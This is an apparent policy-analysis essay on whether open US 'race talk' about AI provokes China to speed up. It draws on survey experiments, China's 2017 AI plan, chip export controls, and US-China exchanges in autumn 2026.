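If race talk works mainly by influencing the speaker's own country, experiments on Americans are more relevant. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in a 2018 survey of American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Some respondents read a message that the United States should stay ahead of China, and others read a warning that an arms race could cause catastrophic accidents. All then rated how strongly they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

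The messages did little to change people's preferences, except that the warning about accidents reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read that warning were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. The call to stay ahead had no comparable effect, perhaps because respondents had heard it before.

This result suggests that a leader who admits the danger while calling for a lead may reduce voters' enthusiasm for racing. His doubts could then slow the race at home even when his fears about China speed it up abroad. But the evidence comes from a single written message that people read once, early in the public debate about AI, and GovAI suggests trying more persuasive formats such as opinion articles and videos.

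Americans have since had eight years to form views about AI, and those views now differ by party. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that men rate American leadership more highly than women do, and that ratings tend to rise with age. A message about China might now mostly remind people which party they support.

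People can want their country to lead in AI and still reject some of the risks of racing. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked American voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, as a majority had in a survey of 2,299 registered voters a year earlier. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. Politicians who cite the race to argue against safety rules may overestimate how much this persuades voters, even if it persuades other politicians.

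A poll of this kind cannot measure how race reasoning affects people's answers, because every respondent heard about China. To measure that, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for half the sample and compare the answers. To measure what candour adds, the pollster would need a third group to read a leader's full reasons, including the leader's doubts and terms for slowing down.

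## How China and the United States have responded to open race talk

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. It included targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including how much the AI industry should be worth at each date. Governments rarely get such a full account of a rival's aims, so if openly stated ambition makes rivals speed up, the effect should be visible in the American response.

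### Washington reads the plan

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, described a contest at least as important as the space race. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020, overtake the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The dates in his forecast match the targets Chinese officials had published in the plan. His speech opens the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of American race talk up to 2023.

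American policy changed afterwards. In August 2018 Congress set up a national security commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 President Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces those controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission.

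China's published aim therefore contributed to American action, though this took five years and the plan was only one of several causes. A State Council plan is also more than talk, because ministries and provincial governments spend money to meet its targets. By 2022 American officials had seen five more years of Chinese research and products. AI had also improved, and officials had been paying closer attention since OpenAI released its GPT-3 model in 2020, so the Pentagon might well have asked for more money even without the plan.

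Race talk in English is also older than the plan. Researchers searched more than 4,000 articles that the news agency Reuters, the website Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. The number that described AI as a contest grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. The researchers counted any contest, including companies competing for talented staff, so the figures do not measure fear of China. Most of these articles described AI as a contest only to explain events. The Americans who used the idea to call for action came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

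### Had Washington spoken first?

The Chinese planners may themselves have been responding to the United States. In October 2016 Barack Obama's White House published two reports on AI, one about policy and one about research funding. The Chinese plan came out nine months later. Its introduction states that the major developed countries see AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and are hurrying to publish their own plans. The American reports were among the most prominent of these foreign plans.

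But the Obama administration's AI reports contain little reasoning about why to race. They deal mostly with research, jobs and safety. If they influenced Beijing, it was probably by showing that Washington took AI seriously, and Washington could hardly have hidden that while funding the research.

AlphaGo's wins at the board game Go may have mattered more than either report. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, while many millions of people in China watched. In May 2017, two months before the plan appeared, it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. Chinese officials could see that a foreign company was ahead in a game invented in their country, without anyone at DeepMind having to mention national rivalry.

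### One argument for opposite policies

American companies soon used the Chinese plan to argue against restrictions on their industry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to senators after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2019 his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, argued against breaking up large technology companies because China would not break up its own. In September 2021 twelve former security officials published a letter claiming that antitrust law would help China. A week later, according to the AI Now Institute, their ties to large technology companies became public. In April 2023 an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, and a senator objected that a pause in AI development would strengthen China.

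Other companies wanted contracts. Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either America or its adversaries would own the technology. Transformer notes that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and that Scale received a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. But the AI Now Institute dates Wang's testimony to July 2023, so it cannot have led to Scale's 2022 deal.

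Both accounts show that companies used the argument, but they provide less evidence about whether it worked. The AI Now Institute gathered examples without comparing them with cases in which companies lobbied on other grounds, and it included remarks by FBI directors and presidents who had nothing to sell. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who regards the race story as largely a fiction. The article does list Transformer's own main funder among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy of slowing China down, even though this could embarrass an ally.

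The same argument has also justified opposite policies. Biden's officials cited the race when they restricted chip sales. Trump kept the language but reversed much of the policy, and in December 2025 he announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calling the decision "nuts". A Chinese planner who knew only that the American president wanted to win could not have predicted whether he would sell chips or withhold them, and would have had to watch what Washington did to find out.

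### What the chip controls can explain

If Chinese leaders have tried harder to build their own technology since 2022, the export controls alone could explain it, even without the speeches. Xinhua, the state news agency, offered this explanation when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Xinhua and internet users in both countries discussed the model.

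DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell it in China under US export controls. A committee of the US House of Representatives took R1 as evidence that the controls had gaps. Xinhua's writers concluded that the controls had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Liu and Widder see this as a self-fulfilling race, in which a Chinese company does well despite the controls and officials in Washington cite its success to justify more of them.

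Talk keeps this cycle going in Washington, but China responds mainly to the chips. Chinese engineers who celebrated R1 on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. They would have had good reason to want a Chinese alternative even without American talk of a race. Liu and Widder analysed what people wrote, so their comparison cannot show how much faster Chinese companies worked as a result.

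Trump's decision to relax controls on the H200 provides a rough test of whether the controls were driving China to make its own chips. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened that effort. Nearly a year later Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that the Chinese were probably many years behind. Bessent favours a harder line on China than some of his colleagues, so he had a motive for suggesting that selling chips achieves little. But if he is right about the orders, the relaxation did little to slow China's drive for independence.

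That drive may be older than the controls, as Anthropic argued in May. Chinese buyers may also have expected Washington to change its mind. It partly did on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Trump's constant talk of winning could also have made the H200 offer look temporary. All three explanations fit the low orders, but only the last involves open race talk.

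The chip shortage also makes it harder to detect any effect of speeches and essays. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A Chinese company already using every chip it can get cannot respond to an alarming essay by training a much larger model. It can work its engineers harder, cut its safety tests or smuggle chips, but outsiders may not notice this for months.

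### The autumn of 2026

Amodei's September essay is the best recent example of something close to candid disclosure. The main events around it were these.

| Date in 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July | | Xi Jinping calls for human control of AI. Z.AI's co-founder tells staff to work on AI that improves itself. |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. | |
| 13 September | Trump says that whoever wins the AI race "wins". | The state security minister describes AI as a main field of rivalry. |
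| 14 September | Trump says the country will keep its lead. | The foreign ministry condemns "fear-mongering". |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington, and he and Trump agree on a dialogue about AI. | |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens chip controls. | *Qiushi*, a Communist Party journal, prints a warning about human survival. |
| 19–20 November | Back in Washington, Trump announces "joint guardrails". | Xi meets Trump in Shenzhen. |
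| Late November | | The head of a state security think tank accuses unnamed countries of containment. |

### Three days in September

Amodei had both called for restraint and argued for staying ahead of China, and each audience responded to the part that concerned it. Altman took up the call for restraint and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

Trump was responding more to critics of AI in general than to Amodei. According to Chen Qingrui's report for the Chinese party newspaper Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Trump likened the critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead. He also posted that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety.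 He wanted some guardrails but thought losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the passages about China on Monday, saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, quoted in Chen Qingrui's report, thought that fear of China was pushing safety aside in American policy. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst quoted in the same report, said the United States would not hold back China's progress.

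Chinese state media carried an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that Sunday, one day after Amodei's essay appeared. It was probably not a response, because a minister's article on national strategy normally takes longer than a day to write and approve. Chen called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He also listed threats from AI to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the armed forces. The new edition of the internet regulator's safety framework, published on Monday, may not have been a response either, since the regulator updates the framework every year.

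That leaves Guo's statement as the only clear Chinese reply in those three days, and it is poor evidence that China sped up. A spokesman would condemn a foreign executive who called Chinese leadership in AI a grave danger whether or not Beijing had changed any budget. Suppose an observer thought there was a 20% chance that the essay would make China hurry. If the ministry would condemn the essay 95% of the time when China was going to hurry and 85% when it was not, Guo's statement should raise the observer's estimate only to about 22%.

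### How an offer to slow down sounded in Beijing

Amodei's conditions for slowing down do not seem to have reassured the Chinese government. Mint reports that the foreign ministry described American calls to slow AI as part of a Cold War playbook for hobbling a rival. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke also found that Beijing saw these calls as an attempt to hold China back.

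Beijing had some reason to read the essay this way, since Amodei tied any slowdown to the American lead and wanted to keep the chip controls. At a national AI conference in July, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, but he had also urged countries to oppose anyone who put one country's security above that of others. Mint reads the second remark as a veiled reference to the chip controls.

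The Chinese reaction shows that reassurance can fail when it comes with a policy the listener already resents. It does not show how Beijing would respond to an unconditional offer, or to one that loosened the chip controls in return for Chinese restraint. Amodei might have got a friendlier answer if he had left out China, but he would have hidden one of his main reasons for limiting the slowdown.

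He may still have done some good in the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that by early December, Amodei had followed the essay with a five-part proposal for AI legislation, and OpenAI had published a measure of how its underlying models were improving, which it thought could help the industry pace itself. OpenAI had also released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they were moving more slowly than they would have without the essay.

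Wang's change of tone is more surprising. In a 2025 advertisement, he told Trump that America must win the AI war. By November 2026 he was chief AI officer at Meta, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he warned people could lose control of AI that improves itself and called for the whole industry to change course. Wang may have changed his mind as the technology improved, or he may never have believed his slogan as firmly as he claimed. Either way, Chinese officials who used the advertisement to predict what American executives would want a year later would have misjudged him.

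### Laboratories that were already hurrying

Chinese companies were trying to catch up before Amodei wrote anything about pacing. In July Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), told employees that it would spend two years on what he called the "Touch High Project", an attempt to build AI that can improve itself. He also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. Z.AI was already pursuing self-improving AI, one of the most dangerous goals in the field, two months before the essay that might have been blamed for provoking it.

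The clearest sign of China responding to an American company's actions came after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws, in the spring. Mint reports that officials in Beijing were alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI claimed in August that it had, but in the autumn 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to produce a model as good.

Actions seem to have mattered more than words in this case, but the two are hard to separate. Few people in China could try Mythos at first, so officials in Beijing must have relied heavily on what Anthropic and its partners said the model could do. But the officials were responding to a claim about capability, which Anthropic could have made without giving any reason to race.

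Chinese engineers seem to have found the American warnings less persuasive than American critics of race talk feared. Some told Mint's reporters that the apocalypse felt like a first-world problem. They thought their models were at least months behind and that any threat to human existence was still distant. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead.

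Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing offers a longer test of whether American essays can persuade Chinese developers. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher published *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, which stated the reasons for racing plainly enough to alert a rival, if published reasons can do that. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the Communist Party had a clear path to being competitive once it "wakes up to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. He also admitted that a tight race would be the most dangerous kind. Transformer notes that he later started a hedge fund, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

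Two and a half years later, Chinese developers appear to accept part of Aschenbrenner's argument. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea very plain. But jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in artificial general intelligence and not yet in superintelligence. They seem to have accepted the goal but not the claim that the winner will dominate the world, which was the part of Aschenbrenner's argument most likely to start a race.

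They could have reached this view without reading him. Chinese researchers use American models, study American papers and hire people who have worked in the United States. Nobody has shown that the essays made a difference.

### Talks, slogans and new chip rules

Xi arrived in Washington eleven days after Amodei's essay. He and Trump agreed during the visit to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Any offense Beijing took at the essay, or at Trump's promises to stay ahead, did not stop it from talking.

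The essay probably did not help bring about the agreement either, since officials from both countries had already discussed AI at preparatory talks in New York in mid-September. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine Beijing Review, mentions these talks and welcomes the dialogue. Paraná shares the worry that race talk can be self-fulfilling, but in his account the rivalry escalates mostly through actions. American restrictions and acceleration reinforce China's efforts at self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington to restrict more.

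In November a Chinese publication came closer than before to Amodei's own warnings. *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, published a warning on 16 November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for slower AI development, and some readers may take the passage as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

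American warnings may have encouraged *Qiushi*'s editors, since Americans had by then been discussing catastrophe loudly for two months. If so, candour about the dangers had an effect its critics seldom mention. But Chinese officials also had their own earlier thinking to draw on. In 2025 the Chinese internet regulator had written that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

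On the day the *Qiushi* article appeared, Washington announced the new restrictions on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures later that week if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. It could do so by letting its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States take effect again, because the suspension of that ban was about to expire.

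China responded to Amodei's essay with a rebuke from a spokesman and to the chip rules with a threat to act. This supports the view that actions matter more than words, as Powers and Strange found with their American respondents. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because China has obvious ways to retaliate against a trade restriction but not against an essay. If Beijing did respond to the essay by speeding up AI development, it would have no reason to say so.

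Trump sent several messages in two days. On 19 November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules. At a press conference the next day, he said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. At the same press conference, Trump repeated that whoever wins the technology wins, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

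Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, and that this had nothing to do with the competition, in which America must stay ahead. Biden and Xi had reached a similar but narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Both governments can accept such rules without slowing the training of their models. Loud race talk evidently did not prevent this agreement, but it could more easily prevent one that restrained the race.

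Chinese leaders may have paid little attention to Trump's slogans because they preferred him to the alternatives. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's best option. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing still regarded Trump as a check on more hawkish people in Washington. Few people talk about winning more than Trump does, but Beijing appears to judge him largely by his actions, which include allowing chip sales to China and meeting Xi three times in a year.

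The complaints that followed the summit also concerned American actions. In late November Fu Xiaoqiang, head of a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, wrote about the risks of AI on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. He accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain adversaries. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he listed their methods as economic decoupling, breaking supply chains and applying their laws abroad. He recommended depending less on foreign technology, stockpiling strategic materials and doing more research. These steps would all help China compete, and he justified them by other countries' actions.

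### What a Chinese speed-up would look like

Any effect of the September essay would be hard to see so soon. China's legislature approves the central budget each March, so any extra money officials sought because of American statements might not appear until 2027. Companies can move faster, but Z.AI's two-year project began before the essay, and its outcome will not show what the company would have done without the essay.

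Researchers could learn more from the timing of smaller decisions. If Chinese laboratories shortened their safety tests in the weeks after Amodei's essay but before the chip rules of 16 November, the essay would be a plausible cause, whereas the rules would better explain a change that came only after them. Records of meetings would help even more, especially if they showed officials citing the essay when they asked for money. Outsiders have none of this evidence, and Chinese companies and officials have little reason to publish it.
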